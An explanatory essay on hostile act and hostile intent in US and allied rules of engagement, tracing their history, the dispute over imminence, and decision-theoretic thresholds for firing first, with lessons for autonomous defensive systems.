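# Hostile act and hostile intent in military rules of engagement, and what they teach about autonomous defence

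## What hostile act and hostile intent mean

Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders that tell a military force when, where, against whom and how it may use force. They normally leave a unit free to defend itself. In US practice, a unit may do so in response to either a hostile act, which is an attack, or hostile intent, which means that an attack looks imminent. Most of the problems with the standard arise because a unit that fires on hostile intent is acting on a prediction.

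### Orders and law

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the baseline rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, issues them. The current rules are the Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE) of June 2005, numbered CJCSI 3121.01B. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, with the core definitions intact but much of the operational detail blacked out. The heads of the regional commands can add to the baseline for their own theatre, and commanders at every level can tighten it, provided they report the restriction up the chain of command.

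The 2005 text is still in use. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose office now uses the title Secretary of War, promised "no stupid rules of engagement". *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an explainer from the news site Military.com, responded that no competent military fights without such rules and called the SROE the backbone of the American rules.

Arrangements vary elsewhere. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) sets out a common model for officers of any country. National authorities issue ROE, as do the governing bodies of organisations such as the UN or NATO. Some countries treat ROE as guidance and others as lawful commands. Governments generally keep the rules for real operations secret, which is a large part of why it was worth spending three years drafting an unclassified handbook.

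The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) is separate from ROE. It consists of treaties and custom, binds both states and individuals, and no commander can waive it. It requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. ROE can be stricter than this law but never looser. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of a handbook for US Army lawyers, gives some reasons for making them stricter. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to avoid provoking a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response. It may also limit a unit abroad for a training exercise to self-defence.

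ROE also cover situations that the law of armed conflict does not. They apply in peacetime, for example when a destroyer passes through a strait. They also cover a soldier's self-defence. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) points out that the law of armed conflict has no provision on this. Gaston drew on more than 75 interviews, mostly about how American, British, French and German troops applied self-defence in Afghanistan, and found no fixed standard for it. The wording of the ROE therefore matters a good deal.

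### The definitions

In the SROE, a hostile act is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the authorities have designated for protection. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of force, that would stop US troops from carrying out their mission, including the recovery of their own people.

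The definition of hostile intent concerns a threat, although the word "intent" suggests a state of mind. Unit commanders may respond to hostile intent only when someone has "demonstrated" it, so they have to judge from conduct and circumstances what is coming. Cole and colleagues break this judgement into capability and intention, and require both. A fisherman who hates the navy but has no means of attacking it does not show hostile intent, and neither does an allied frigate, which has ample means but no wish to use them. Cole and colleagues consider hostile intent demonstrated when there is a reasonable belief, given everything known at the time, that an attack is imminent. Because the belief is judged on what was known at the time, a crew can kill someone harmless by honest mistake and still have followed the rules.

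Under the SROE, too, the decision rests on all the facts known at the time. US forces may make it "at any level", so a junior sailor at a gun may have to decide, not just an admiral. The SROE also state that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", a sentence that allies and lawyers still argue over.

What counts as evidence? Cole and colleagues list some examples:

- aiming weapons
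- taking up an attack profile (the course, speed or height that an attacker would use)
- closing to within weapon range
- illuminating a target with radar or a laser
- passing on targeting information
- laying mines
- failing to respond to queries and warnings

They warn that no checklist settles the matter. The maritime part of the SROE gives the same warning, followed by examples that the Department of Defense blacked out. One legible fragment reads "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when". The secrecy makes some sense, since an opponent who knew the list could stay just short of the behaviour it describes. But it also means that people who might be fired on under these rules cannot know exactly which behaviour to avoid.

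### Conduct and status

Hostile act and hostile intent both concern conduct, but a force may also fire on someone because of status. Once the proper authority has named an army, a militia or a terrorist group a declared hostile force, US troops may attack its members without first seeing them do anything threatening. *Rules of Engagement* says the basis for engagement then "shifts from conduct to status". Members who surrender, or who are too wounded or sick to fight, remain protected from attack. Only certain authorities can make the declaration, and the paragraph that names them is secret.

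When a force has been declared hostile, a crew's main difficulty is identifying who belongs to it. A sleeping enemy soldier is as lawful a target as a charging one, because the rule depends on status. When the rules instead require a hostile act or hostile intent, the crew may know exactly who the other party is and still not know what he will do next.

The other party's conduct justifies unit self-defence, which is a commander's authority to defend the unit and nearby friendly forces without asking permission. The SROE make this an obligation as well as a right, so a commander who sees an attack coming and does not try to stop it has failed in a duty. Commanders may restrict how individual members of a unit defend themselves, because the rules treat individual self-defence as part of the unit's. Only the President or the Secretary can authorise the defence of foreign troops or foreign civilians.

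Permission to use force in self-defence lasts only while the other side keeps attacking or threatening to attack. The defender may hit back harder than the attacker did, but the nature, duration and scope of the force should not exceed what a decisive response requires. Lawyers call this limit proportionality, and the Department of Defense text warns against confusing it with the effort to limit civilian harm in offensive operations.

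Escalation of force is the set of graduated steps that come before lethal force: showing presence, calling out, signalling with lights or noise, displaying weapons and firing warning shots. US forces should warn the other party and give it a chance to withdraw "when time and circumstances permit", so they may skip the steps when there is no time. The steps give a harmless stranger a chance to leave. They also provide evidence of intent, since someone who keeps approaching after a warning shot seems more threatening than someone who has not been warned. But Cole and colleagues allow a crew to treat silence after a warning as evidence of hostile intent, so a stranger who didn't hear the warning can seem more dangerous because they didn't respond.

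### A speedboat at 30 knots

Suppose a destroyer is moving slowly through international waters near a busy coast, in peacetime. Radar picks up a small boat five nautical miles away, heading straight for the ship at 30 knots (about 15 metres a second). It will arrive in ten minutes. The watch officer calls the boat on channel 16, the common ship-to-ship radio channel, and asks it to identify itself and state its intentions. Nobody answers. The officer calls again, using the model warning that Cole and colleagues suggest, which includes the phrase "You are standing into danger" and asks the boat to reply or turn to a stated course at once. The boat still does not respond.

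The distances and events in this table are invented, but the times follow from the speed.

| Distance | Time left | What the crew observes | What the crew infers | What the rules permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nautical miles | 10 minutes | Speed and heading | Very little | Radio queries |
| 2 nautical miles | 4 minutes | No reply to two calls; the destroyer turns and the boat turns with it | The boat is steering for the ship on purpose | Warnings, lights, horn, and warning shots unless the mission's ROE forbid them |
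| 500 metres | 32 seconds | The boat has not slowed after warning shots; a man swings a mounted gun towards the bridge | An attack is imminent | Lethal force, on hostile intent |
| 300 metres | 19 seconds | The gun fires | Nothing about purpose | Lethal force, on a hostile act |

The two middle columns separate what people or sensors can observe, such as speed, heading, weapons and silence, from purpose, which must always be inferred. Nearly every observation used to infer purpose has a possible explanation other than hostile intent. Smugglers and coastguards also drive fast. A silent radio may be broken, switched off or tuned to another channel, or the person at the wheel may not speak English. The turn at two miles is better evidence, because the destroyer's crew tested whether the boat would follow, and it did. Even so, a boat that follows a ship may be harassing it with no plan to attack.

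In May 2020, a month after Iranian vessels had manoeuvred close to the destroyer USS Paul Hamilton and other American ships, the US Navy told mariners in and around the Gulf to stay at least 100 metres from its warships. Armed vessels that came closer, according to Seapower's *Navy Issues 100-Meter Standoff Warning in Central Command AOR*, "may be interpreted as a threat". At 30 knots a boat covers 100 metres in between six and seven seconds, so a captain who waited for it to reach that line would have almost no time to decide. A US official told Stewart and Ali (2020), in *US Tells Gulf Mariners to Stay Clear of Its Warships*, that the notice did not change the rules of engagement. Crossing the line adds to the evidence of hostile intent, but the captain still has to judge whether an attack is coming before firing. The captain may also fire on a boat much farther out if its conduct already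 shows hostile intent.

Changing the details shows what each permission to fire depends on. If the boat turns away at 400 metres and its gunner lets go of the weapon before anyone fires, the threat has ended and the destroyer may no longer shoot. If a government has declared the boat's navy a hostile force, the destroyer may fire as soon as its crew has identified the boat, even at five miles, and the radio calls no longer matter.

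In the worst variation, the lookouts see a closed hull, two men and no weapon at 500 metres. The boat may be carrying explosives, in which case the first hostile act will be the detonation against the destroyer's side, and permission to fire only in response to a hostile act would be useless to the crew. Or the two men may have a dead radio and have misjudged how a warship behaves. The captain has half a minute to decide, based only on the boat's speed, heading and silence.

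### Two ways to be wrong

The captain can err by firing on men who were harmless, which is a false alarm, or by holding fire on a boat that then explodes, which is a miss.

False alarms can happen without carelessness. An American commander who had worked at NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan told Gaston that soldiers at checkpoints had shot drivers whose speeding cars looked like bombs. In the case he described, the car was speeding to get a pregnant woman to a hospital. The soldier had followed the rules, and the family had done nothing wrong. The best-known false alarm at sea came in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

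Soldiers tend to worry more about misses. A British soldier told Gaston that a narrow right of self-defence brought "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Her interviews also showed that troops who are not allowed to act on an ambiguous threat can be unable to protect the civilians they were sent to protect.

A captain who decides to fire on weaker evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and waiting for stronger evidence has the opposite effect. Changing the threshold therefore reduces deaths from one kind of error but increases deaths from the other. To reduce both, the crew needs better information or more time, and they have less time every second because the boat is approaching at 15 metres a second.

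Armed forces need permission to act on predicted aggression because waiting can be fatal. This permission is risky because the prediction can be wrong, and because someone who already wants to shoot can usually find a threat to cite. The question is how much evidence should be required before shooting, and what checks there should be on the person judging it.

Anyone who designs an autonomous system that may defend itself or others faces the same question. The designer has to answer much of it in advance, through rules and thresholds, whereas a navy can leave more to the captain's judgment at the time.

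## What the rules say and where states disagree

The American permission to fire first in self-defence grew out of Cold War naval encounters, when US and Soviet warships routinely shadowed each other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to protect their aircraft carriers from a Soviet first strike, but also to stop a local commander from starting a world war by overreacting to a minor provocation. Corn (2016), a US Army colonel and former legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, traces the present rules to this period in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* and argues that this origin still causes problems.

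### From peacetime rules to standing rules

The Joint Chiefs issued instructions to the Air Force on intercepting aircraft in 1954 and officially adopted the nickname "rules of engagement" in 1958. The rules used in Korea and Vietnam followed no standard form. In 1979 Admiral Thomas Hayward ordered a study to gather the scattered guidance into one document, which became the Worldwide Peacetime Rules of Engagement for Seaborne Forces of 1981.

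An expanded version in 1986 covered all US forces. Its most relevant change gave naval forces standing authority, approved by the Secretary of Defense, to use force in anticipation of an imminent attack as well as in response to an actual one.

Between those two versions, on 23 October 1983, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the US Marines' compound at Beirut airport and killed 241 American servicemen. A Defense Department commission under Admiral Robert Long examined the guards' rules, among other things. Since May of that year the Marines had worked from two different cards, a blue one for guarding the embassy and a white one for everyone else. The commission concluded, in a passage that Corn quotes, that the mission statement, the original rules and the two cards "contributed to a mind-set that detracted from the readiness" of the force to meet a terrorist threat. This finding about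 readiness doesn't establish that looser rules would have stopped the truck.

In October 1988 the Joint Chiefs amended the rules again, mainly because commanders had applied the new self-defence authority inconsistently. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark had failed to stop an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the Vincennes had made the opposite error by shooting down the airliner.

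These peacetime rules were still written mainly for ships, and they applied only short of war or prolonged conflict. After the Cold War, peacekeeping and humanitarian missions put ground troops among people who might or might not be hostile, a situation the Navy had long faced. An Army-led group reviewed the rules, and in 1994 the SROE replaced them. The SROE combined permanent rules on self-defence with a list of extra measures that commanders could add for a particular mission. A revision in January 2000 kept this structure.

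The 2005 version, a "comprehensive update and replacement" according to its summary of changes, added a companion set of rules for forces working inside the United States. Major Eric Montalvo, a US military lawyer, published *When Did Imminent Stop Meaning Immediate?* in 2013. Gaston reports Montalvo's argument that the definition of imminence also stopped requiring an immediate threat in 2005.

Corn wrote in 2016 that a third revision was under way, but in 2025 Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* still gave 2005 as the date of the latest version. The 2005 text is still in use, so American forces have worked under the same definition of imminence for more than twenty years.

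### How soon is imminent?

Under the disputed sentence, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". An attack therefore need not be seconds away to count as imminent, but the definition does not specify whether it may be an hour or a week away.

The traditional test is far stricter. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada at night and seized the Caroline, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels against British rule. The raiders set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls, and at least one American died. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The British envoy, Lord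 Ashburton, accepted this test in 1842, but the two governments ended their correspondence still disagreeing about whether the raid had met it.

Taken literally, Webster's wording is a poor guide for a watch officer. The SROE require the officer to weigh all the facts known at the time, and someone with "no moment for deliberation" can't do that.

Article 51 of the UN Charter (1945) preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others argue that the word "inherent" retains the older right described in the Caroline letters, which includes using force against an imminent attack. The United States takes the second view, and Corn describes the 1986 naval authority as an exercise of that anticipatory right.

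If "imminent" doesn't mean "immediate", some other limit must determine when a defender may act. One candidate is the last window of opportunity, which allows action when waiting longer would mean losing the chance to stop the attack. A US military lawyer gave Gaston an example from eastern Afghanistan. Men carry what look like weapons over the Pakistani border, at a known transfer point where no civilians live. No troops are nearby, so nobody is in immediate danger. Some commanders would still fire in self-defence, reasoning that this was the last or only opportunity to remove a clear threat.

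The Caroline test concerns the time left until the attack, while this last-window test concerns the time left until the defender can no longer prevent it. These times can differ widely, and the newer test can be stricter. If the speedboat is ten minutes from a destroyer whose guns can still stop it at 500 metres, the captain has more than nine minutes of later opportunities to fire, so under the last-window test he should hold fire.

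A German commander who had served alongside Americans at headquarters told Gaston about a bomb-maker in a remote village, who was working on a device that could not reach any troops for several days because the roads were so bad. The commander said that Americans would regard the man as a lawful target and Germans would not. On the last-window reading, the answer depends on whether anyone could find the man again or intercept the bomb on the road.

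So the defender has to predict both that the attack will come and that there will be no later chance to stop it. The second prediction is easy to assert and hard to check afterwards, because firing removes the later chances. The window test limits the defender only if somebody has to explain what the other chances were and why they would have failed.

### Should soldiers have the looser test?

In a 2011 speech, John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, argued for flexibility in judging whether an attack is imminent. He said that terrorist groups can strike with little notice and don't mass troops at a border, wear uniforms or carry their arms openly, so a government that waits for these traditional signs of an attack may act too late.

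Corn objects that this is an argument about nations. The law on when a state may go to war governs whether a government may attack another state or a terrorist group, and was never meant for a rifleman. In his example, an infantry platoon is guarding a food-distribution point after a natural disaster when armed bandits try to steal the food. The platoon may defend itself, but nobody would call that the national self-defence of the United States. In Corn's view, the SROE nevertheless base the platoon's right on the same principles as the nation's. As the US government's view of anticipatory self-defence broadened, so did the rules for small units.

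He concedes that his objection is much weaker at sea. It is reasonable to treat an attack on a warship as an attack on the nation because of the kind of force needed to damage one. The standing permission to anticipate an attack was originally written for ships, and a carrier that waits for the first missile may be unable to defend itself afterwards.

Montalvo argues that the 2005 wording directly followed the Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy, which claimed a right to act against threats whose time and place were still uncertain. The US government later backed away from that claim, and a handbook for US military lawyers now describes force against non-imminent threats as illegal, but the SROE sentence remains. Montalvo also argues that a broad reading of imminence gives troops more authority to fire on perceived threats and so raises the risk to civilians. The dates suggest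 that the strategy influenced the 2005 wording, but they don't prove it. The Joint Chiefs had already given forces permission to act on a prediction in 1986, before either document.

The same caution applies to Corn's most striking example. When US Marines attacked the Iraqi city of Fallujah in late 2004, their commanders had declared no force hostile, so the Marines were supposed to fire only in self-defence. But their orders treated anyone openly carrying arms in the area as demonstrating a hostile act or intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Marines could therefore shoot a whole class of people on sight and call it self-defence, although they were targeting by status rather than conduct. The attack took place months before the 2005 text appeared, so the sentence about imminence can't be the whole explanation.

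Corn accepts that most such engagements in Iraq and Afghanistan were lawful on another ground, because the law of armed conflict allows troops to attack civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. This authority is much broader than ordinary self-defence. Corn would have soldiers use it in war and keep self-defence narrow, so that they don't carry habits from a war zone into a relief mission.

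Soldiers answer that commanders can withdraw offensive authority for political reasons, as NATO commanders partly did in Afghanistan from 2009, and that a soldier with only a narrow right of self-defence may then be unable to respond to a threat that everyone around him can see. Gaston would keep such restrictions from removing the authority to respond to indirect threats, but would still set an outer limit on imminence. Corn would presumably reply that commanders impose these restrictions deliberately, and that a definition broad enough to get around them defeats their purpose.

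This stems from a disagreement about who holds the right of self-defence. First Lieutenant Michael Behenna took a detainee to a remote spot in Iraq, questioned him at gunpoint without authority, and shot him dead. Behenna claimed that the man had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the pistol. A court-martial convicted him in 2009, and an appeals court held that he had lost any right to self-defence by starting an unlawful armed assault. Thirty-seven retired generals, admirals and other senior officers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, arguing that nobody in a combat zone should automatically forfeit that right. Corn blames the word "inherent", which the drafters of the SROE took from Article 51, for encouraging soldiers to think of self-defence as a personal right that no order can limit. He thinks that soldiers on a mission act for the state, which may decide how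 much force they can use.

Corn's argument seems stronger for ground forces. Brennan's reasons concern governments hunting concealed groups and don't easily apply to a private at a checkpoint. The looser wording is easier to defend at sea, especially if a captain reads it as permission to act only at the last good chance.

### The same words in five systems

American, British, French and German officers all use the term "hostile intent", but it has a different legal function for each of them. The table draws on Gaston's comparison of the four countries and on the NATO definition that Corn cites.

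| | Source of the soldier's right | Meaning of "imminent" in self-defence | Role of hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The nation's right to defend itself | Not necessarily immediate | Triggers self-defence, with no further authority needed |
| NATO | Left to each member state | "Manifest, instant, and overwhelming" | Separate rules, numbered 421 to 424, allow attacks on threats that are not imminent |
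| Britain | Domestic criminal law | Immediate | An offensive power that a commander must authorise |
| France | The criminal code | Virtually simultaneous with the response | An offensive power that usually needs a commander's approval |
| Germany | Domestic criminal law | Immediate | A basis for offensive targeting |

The NATO definition clearly echoes Webster's letter of 1841. NATO's drafters and the Americans both borrowed standards that diplomats had written for states, but NATO's was stricter.

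Comparing definitions can mislead because states may use the same term differently. The American definition of hostile intent requires a threat of imminent force, while the British rule 421 in Afghanistan covered hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack". An American and a British officer could therefore agree that a man had shown hostile intent but disagree about whether an attack was imminent. A German military lawyer told Gaston that his country's notion of self-defence was narrower than the American one "because we require imminence", although the SROE also require it.

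Some European rules were therefore permissive too. From May 2009, rules 421 and 422 gave British ground and helicopter forces in Helmand standing permission to attack some people who posed no imminent threat, such as those laying mines on a likely NATO route, without asking first. But a named commander had granted that permission and could withdraw it. The American power was part of the right of self-defence, so NATO's 2009 restrictions affected it much less.

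French law is the strictest of the four. A soldier must be able to identify the attacker clearly, must respond immediately and in strict proportion, and must stop when the attack stops. Gaston found that French forces often applied these criminal-law limits to their offensive rules too. Britain may be moving towards the looser American position. Gaston suggests that its August 2015 drone strike in Syria, on two British men whom the government suspected of plotting attacks, was a step in that direction.

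Under the SROE, an American unit serving under a foreign commander follows the coalition's rules for carrying out the mission but keeps its own right of self-defence. If the two appear to conflict, the unit refers the question up the American chain of command and works under US rules until it gets an answer. One military lawyer told Corn that some units in Afghanistan, instead of asking a higher headquarters for authority under the coalition's 421 series, often justified a strike as self-defence on an expanded idea of imminence.

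### Sorting the signs of an attack

The Sanremo handbook by Cole and colleagues gives the fullest public list of indicators. They fall into three useful groups: signs that the other party has the means to attack (capability), is in a position to use them (opportunity), or is acting as if he will attack (behaviour).

| Indicator | Chiefly evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laying mines | Capability and behaviour | Whose ships the mines are meant for |
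| Closing to within weapon range | Opportunity | Whether this is ordinary traffic in a narrow strait |
| Taking up an attack profile | Opportunity and behaviour | Whether the course and speed match by chance |
| Aiming weapons | Behaviour | Whether it is a bluff |
| Illuminating a target with radar or laser | Behaviour | Whether the crew is tracking or harassing |
| Passing on targeting information | Behaviour | What the message contains |
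| Failing to respond to queries and warnings | Behaviour | Whether anyone heard them |

Hardly any of these establish capability, which a crew usually has to judge from intelligence or by recognising the type of boat or aircraft. Sensors measure opportunity well because it depends mostly on distance, course and speed. Behaviour bears most directly on purpose, but it also has many possible innocent explanations.

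Some indicators of hostile intent are of little use in certain contexts. NATO's examples of hostile intent include the use of "tattletales", ships that trail a force and report its position. American and Soviet ships trailed each other this way for years during the Cold War without firing. A captain could learn almost nothing from a trailing ship about whether an attack was coming that day, although its presence would have made an attack easier.

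In the released SROE, the Department of Defense blacked out the indicators for aircraft but left a list of reasons for doubt. Before firing at something in the air, commanders are to consider whether:

- it could be a civilian aircraft
- the crew could be lost, in distress or trying to defect
- hijackers could be in control
- there is anyone aboard at all

Foreigners also draw inferences about American intent, so the US rules require a commander to send a deception plan up for review if others could interpret it as demonstrating hostile intent.

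### Who decides, and how sure they must be

For ships and aircraft, the SROE direct commanders to judge hostile intent using intelligence, political and military circumstances, and the other side's technological capabilities. A sailor at a gun is unlikely to know much of this, but the rules let him decide anyway because there may be no time to ask anyone who knows more.

The central definition does not state how sure the person applying it must be. This omission is odd because other parts of the same document come closer to setting a standard. Inside the United States, commanders may use deadly force in self-defence when they "reasonably believe" that a person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only if lesser means have failed or can't reasonably be used. An appendix on space operations also refers to a commander's "reasonable belief". The chapter on support for anti-drug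 operations abroad, which governs when American personnel may accompany those operations, defines imminent as meaning that all available facts indicate hostile action is "about to occur". For deliberate attacks, a US rules card that Corn cites required "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target.

The drafters gave no reason for leaving the standard out of the main definition. One likely reason is that the same definition has to work for a submarine, a convoy and a satellite operator. Another is that a gunner might delay while deciding whether he had reached a stated degree of proof. The Department of Defense text calls for rules and training that "avoid any hesitation when determining whether and how to use force".

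In practice, lawyers who review a shooting ask whether the belief was reasonable, as Cole and colleagues would. But two reasonable people can agree that a boat is probably harmless and still disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance of a bomb is enough to fire. Neither the SROE nor the European rules settle that question, although a French soldier must at least be sure who is attacking him.

These texts show what a government permits but not what its troops will do. Few soldiers read the SROE. According to Just Security, commanders at as many as nine levels may elaborate the rules before they reach a soldier's pocket card. Experience then shapes how the soldier understands the card. The same SROE definitions applied in Afghanistan and on the 2010 disaster relief mission in Haiti, but an officer at the Army's Center for Law and Military Operations told Corn that troops of the 82nd Airborne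 Division arrived in Haiti with an overly aggressive approach to self-defence that they had brought from Afghanistan.

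## The arithmetic of firing first

Whether a one-in-ten chance of a bomb justifies firing depends partly on how the harm of firing by mistake compares with the harm of holding fire by mistake. Decision theory turns that comparison into a threshold probability for firing. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) derives the same formula for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill.

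### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that a contact (any boat or aircraft that a crew is tracking) is about to attack. L_false is the loss from a false alarm, and L_miss is the loss from a miss. If the captain fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. If the captain holds fire, it is p × L_miss. Firing has the lower expected loss when

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

This assumes that firing always stops the attack. It also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, so the deaths of real attackers don't count.

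If a false alarm kills 290 people, as it did on the airliner, and a miss kills 37 sailors, as it did on the Stark, the threshold for firing is about 89%. But a captain must decide before knowing how many sailors a missile would kill, and may assume the worst. If that means losing a crew of 400, the threshold falls to about 42%, even though the evidence about the aircraft is the same.

The figures below are illustrative and count only lives.

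| Loss from a false alarm | Loss from a miss | Chance that firing stops an attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 37 | 100% | 89% |
| 290 | 400 | 100% | 42% |
| 290 | 400 | 50% | 59% |
| 29 (290 foreigners, each counted as a tenth of a sailor) | 400 | 100% | 7% |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | 9% |

If firing stops an attack only half the time, it saves fewer lives on average, so the captain needs to be surer that the target is hostile before killing someone.

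The last row fits the speedboat with two men aboard, if a bomb would kill 20 sailors. Under the formula, a one-in-ten chance of attack is then just enough to justify firing. But a captain who fired on ten such boats would, on average, kill 18 harmless people to save 20 sailors. The test in the Sanremo handbook is a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent, and few people would say a 10% chance supports that belief. The legal test therefore protects the two men better than the formula does.

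*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) rejects probability as a sufficient basis for killing. It describes a drone that relies on probabilities for low-risk tasks such as navigation, but must have knowledge before it targets anyone with lethal force. Requiring knowledge would prevent many false alarms, but it would also leave the destroyer almost defenceless against the speedboat with a closed hull, because the crew can't know what is inside.

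### Base rates

The captain also has to estimate p, which depends as much on the base rate, the share of all contacts that are attackers, as on how suspicious the contact seems. The usual mistake is to ignore the base rate.

Suppose that one contact in 500 is hostile, and that half of attackers but only 1% of harmless contacts show a certain cue, such as a fast approach straight at the ship. An attacker is then 50 times as likely as a harmless contact to show the cue, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Among 500,000 contacts, 500 of the 1,000 attackers would show the cue, and so would 4,990 of the harmless contacts. Only 500 of the 5,490 contacts showing the cue, or about 9%, would be hostile.

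The calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 499, and the cue multiplies them by 50, giving 50 to 499. To reach the 42% threshold, the captain would need evidence with a total likelihood ratio of about 360, including the cue. The 89% threshold would require a ratio of about 3,900.

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries faced a much lower base rate of enemy objects in Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Patriot batteries also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%, which is consistent with two out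 of eleven engagements.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the base-rate argument in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He said the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. The argument is sound, but it helps only a crew that knows its target is an aeroplane. The Patriot system had classified one of the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

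### Counting one cue twice

If a crew sees two independent cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 50, the ratios multiply to 2,500. The second cue raises the probability of an attack from 9% to about 83%. That is enough for a captain with a 42% threshold, but not for one with an 89% threshold.

If both cues reflect the same error, the second adds no information, and the probability that the contact is hostile is still 9%. A captain who treats the cues as independent, and fires because the probability appears to be 83%, is firing on a contact that is ten times more likely to be harmless than hostile.

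If the speedboat doesn't answer two radio calls, the second silence adds little evidence, because a dead radio would explain both. The boat's turn to follow the destroyer is separate evidence, since a dead radio wouldn't cause it. Many pairs of cues fall between these two cases. The captain should ask how much likelier the new cue is from an attacker than from a harmless contact, *given the first cue*. If the answer is five times rather than 50, the two cues together put the chance that the boat is an attacker at about 33%.

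The same caution applies to a person who checks a machine. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) considers a weapon that fires only if operator and machine agree. It hits a protected person or object only when both misperceive the target. If each independently makes that mistake once in 100 cases, the weapon makes it once in 10,000. If the operator just reads the machine's conclusion off a screen, the rate stays at one in 100. Requiring agreement also lets more attackers through. If operator and machine each recognise 90% of real attackers, again independently, together they will stop only 81%.

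Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measured how much a human contributes to the outcome in a system of this kind. In their model the contribution is often small, even when the human performs major functions. They warn in particular about operators who depend entirely on automated information they cannot evaluate.

### What waiting is worth

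The threshold formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which a captain usually has. According to Foo and Chang, waiting is justified only if the next piece of evidence will reduce the expected loss by more than the delay will increase it.

Suppose an aircraft approaching a ship with a crew of 400 is either an attacker or an airliner with 290 people aboard, and the captain puts the chance of an attack at 50%. This is above the 42% threshold, and firing now has an expected loss of 145 lives, against 200 for never firing. But a lookout will be able to identify the aircraft with certainty in one more minute. Waiting leads to deaths only if the aircraft is hostile and the captain loses the chance to stop it during that minute. If the risk of losing that chance is 10%, waiting has an expected loss of 20 lives (0.5 × 0.1 × 400). Waiting remains the better choice until the risk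 reaches about 73%. If the lookout is right only four times out of five, that limit drops to just under 50%.

*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) solves a general version of this problem. An observer watches a noisy signal about whether a reward is good or bad, and can claim the reward only until a random deadline. For example, a company may be interviewing a candidate who could accept another job. While time remains, the observer should require a higher probability that the reward is good than the break-even figure, because the signal may still change the decision. Under certain technical conditions, the required probability converges to the same ratio as the firing threshold at the final deadline, though it need not fall steadily before then.

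So the simple threshold is right only at the last opportunity to act, which supports the last-window reading of imminence. An imminent attack may be easier to predict than a distant one, but it also leaves less time to find out whether the prediction is wrong. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a study of programs that must decide in limited time, uses "herald" for a signal that a deadline is close. When the man on the speedboat swings his gun towards the bridge, the movement is a herald as well as evidence of an attack, because it shows the captain that little time is left to decide.

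A captain can't justify firing early by claiming that the next report is bound to confirm the threat. If the captain expects confirmation, the present estimate of the threat should already be higher. Foo and Chang use the mathematical form of this point, which is that the expected change in a correctly calculated probability is zero.

In *Preventive War*, the American judge Richard Posner (2004) applied expected costs to whole wars, arguing that a government should compare the costs and benefits of attacking rather than treat imminence as an absolute condition. His example, which *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) quotes to mock it, begins with a 50% chance of a future attack that would cost the victim 100. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2004), replied in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* that the relevant alternative to war now is to "wait and see". He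 argued that over a few months the consequences of waiting are fairly easy to describe, while those of a war are not, and that people who favour a war tend to underestimate that uncertainty. One of his readers added that a country that waits can still start a war later, but it cannot undo a war it has started.

These objections are weaker in the destroyer's case. The captain can't recall a shell, but with half a minute left, holding fire soon becomes irreversible too. The objections are much stronger when a government has months to spare, or when a captain's contact is still ten minutes away.

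### Errors across a fleet

A fleet that meets 1,000 contacts a day and mistakes one harmless contact in 10,000 for an attacker will fire on someone harmless about every ten days. Its chance of getting through a 30-day month without a mistake is about 5%. In a year with one real attacker, the fleet will also fire on about 36 harmless contacts. The Defense Science Board made a similar calculation for Iraq. With about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 flights, there could have been millions of occasions on which a battery observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

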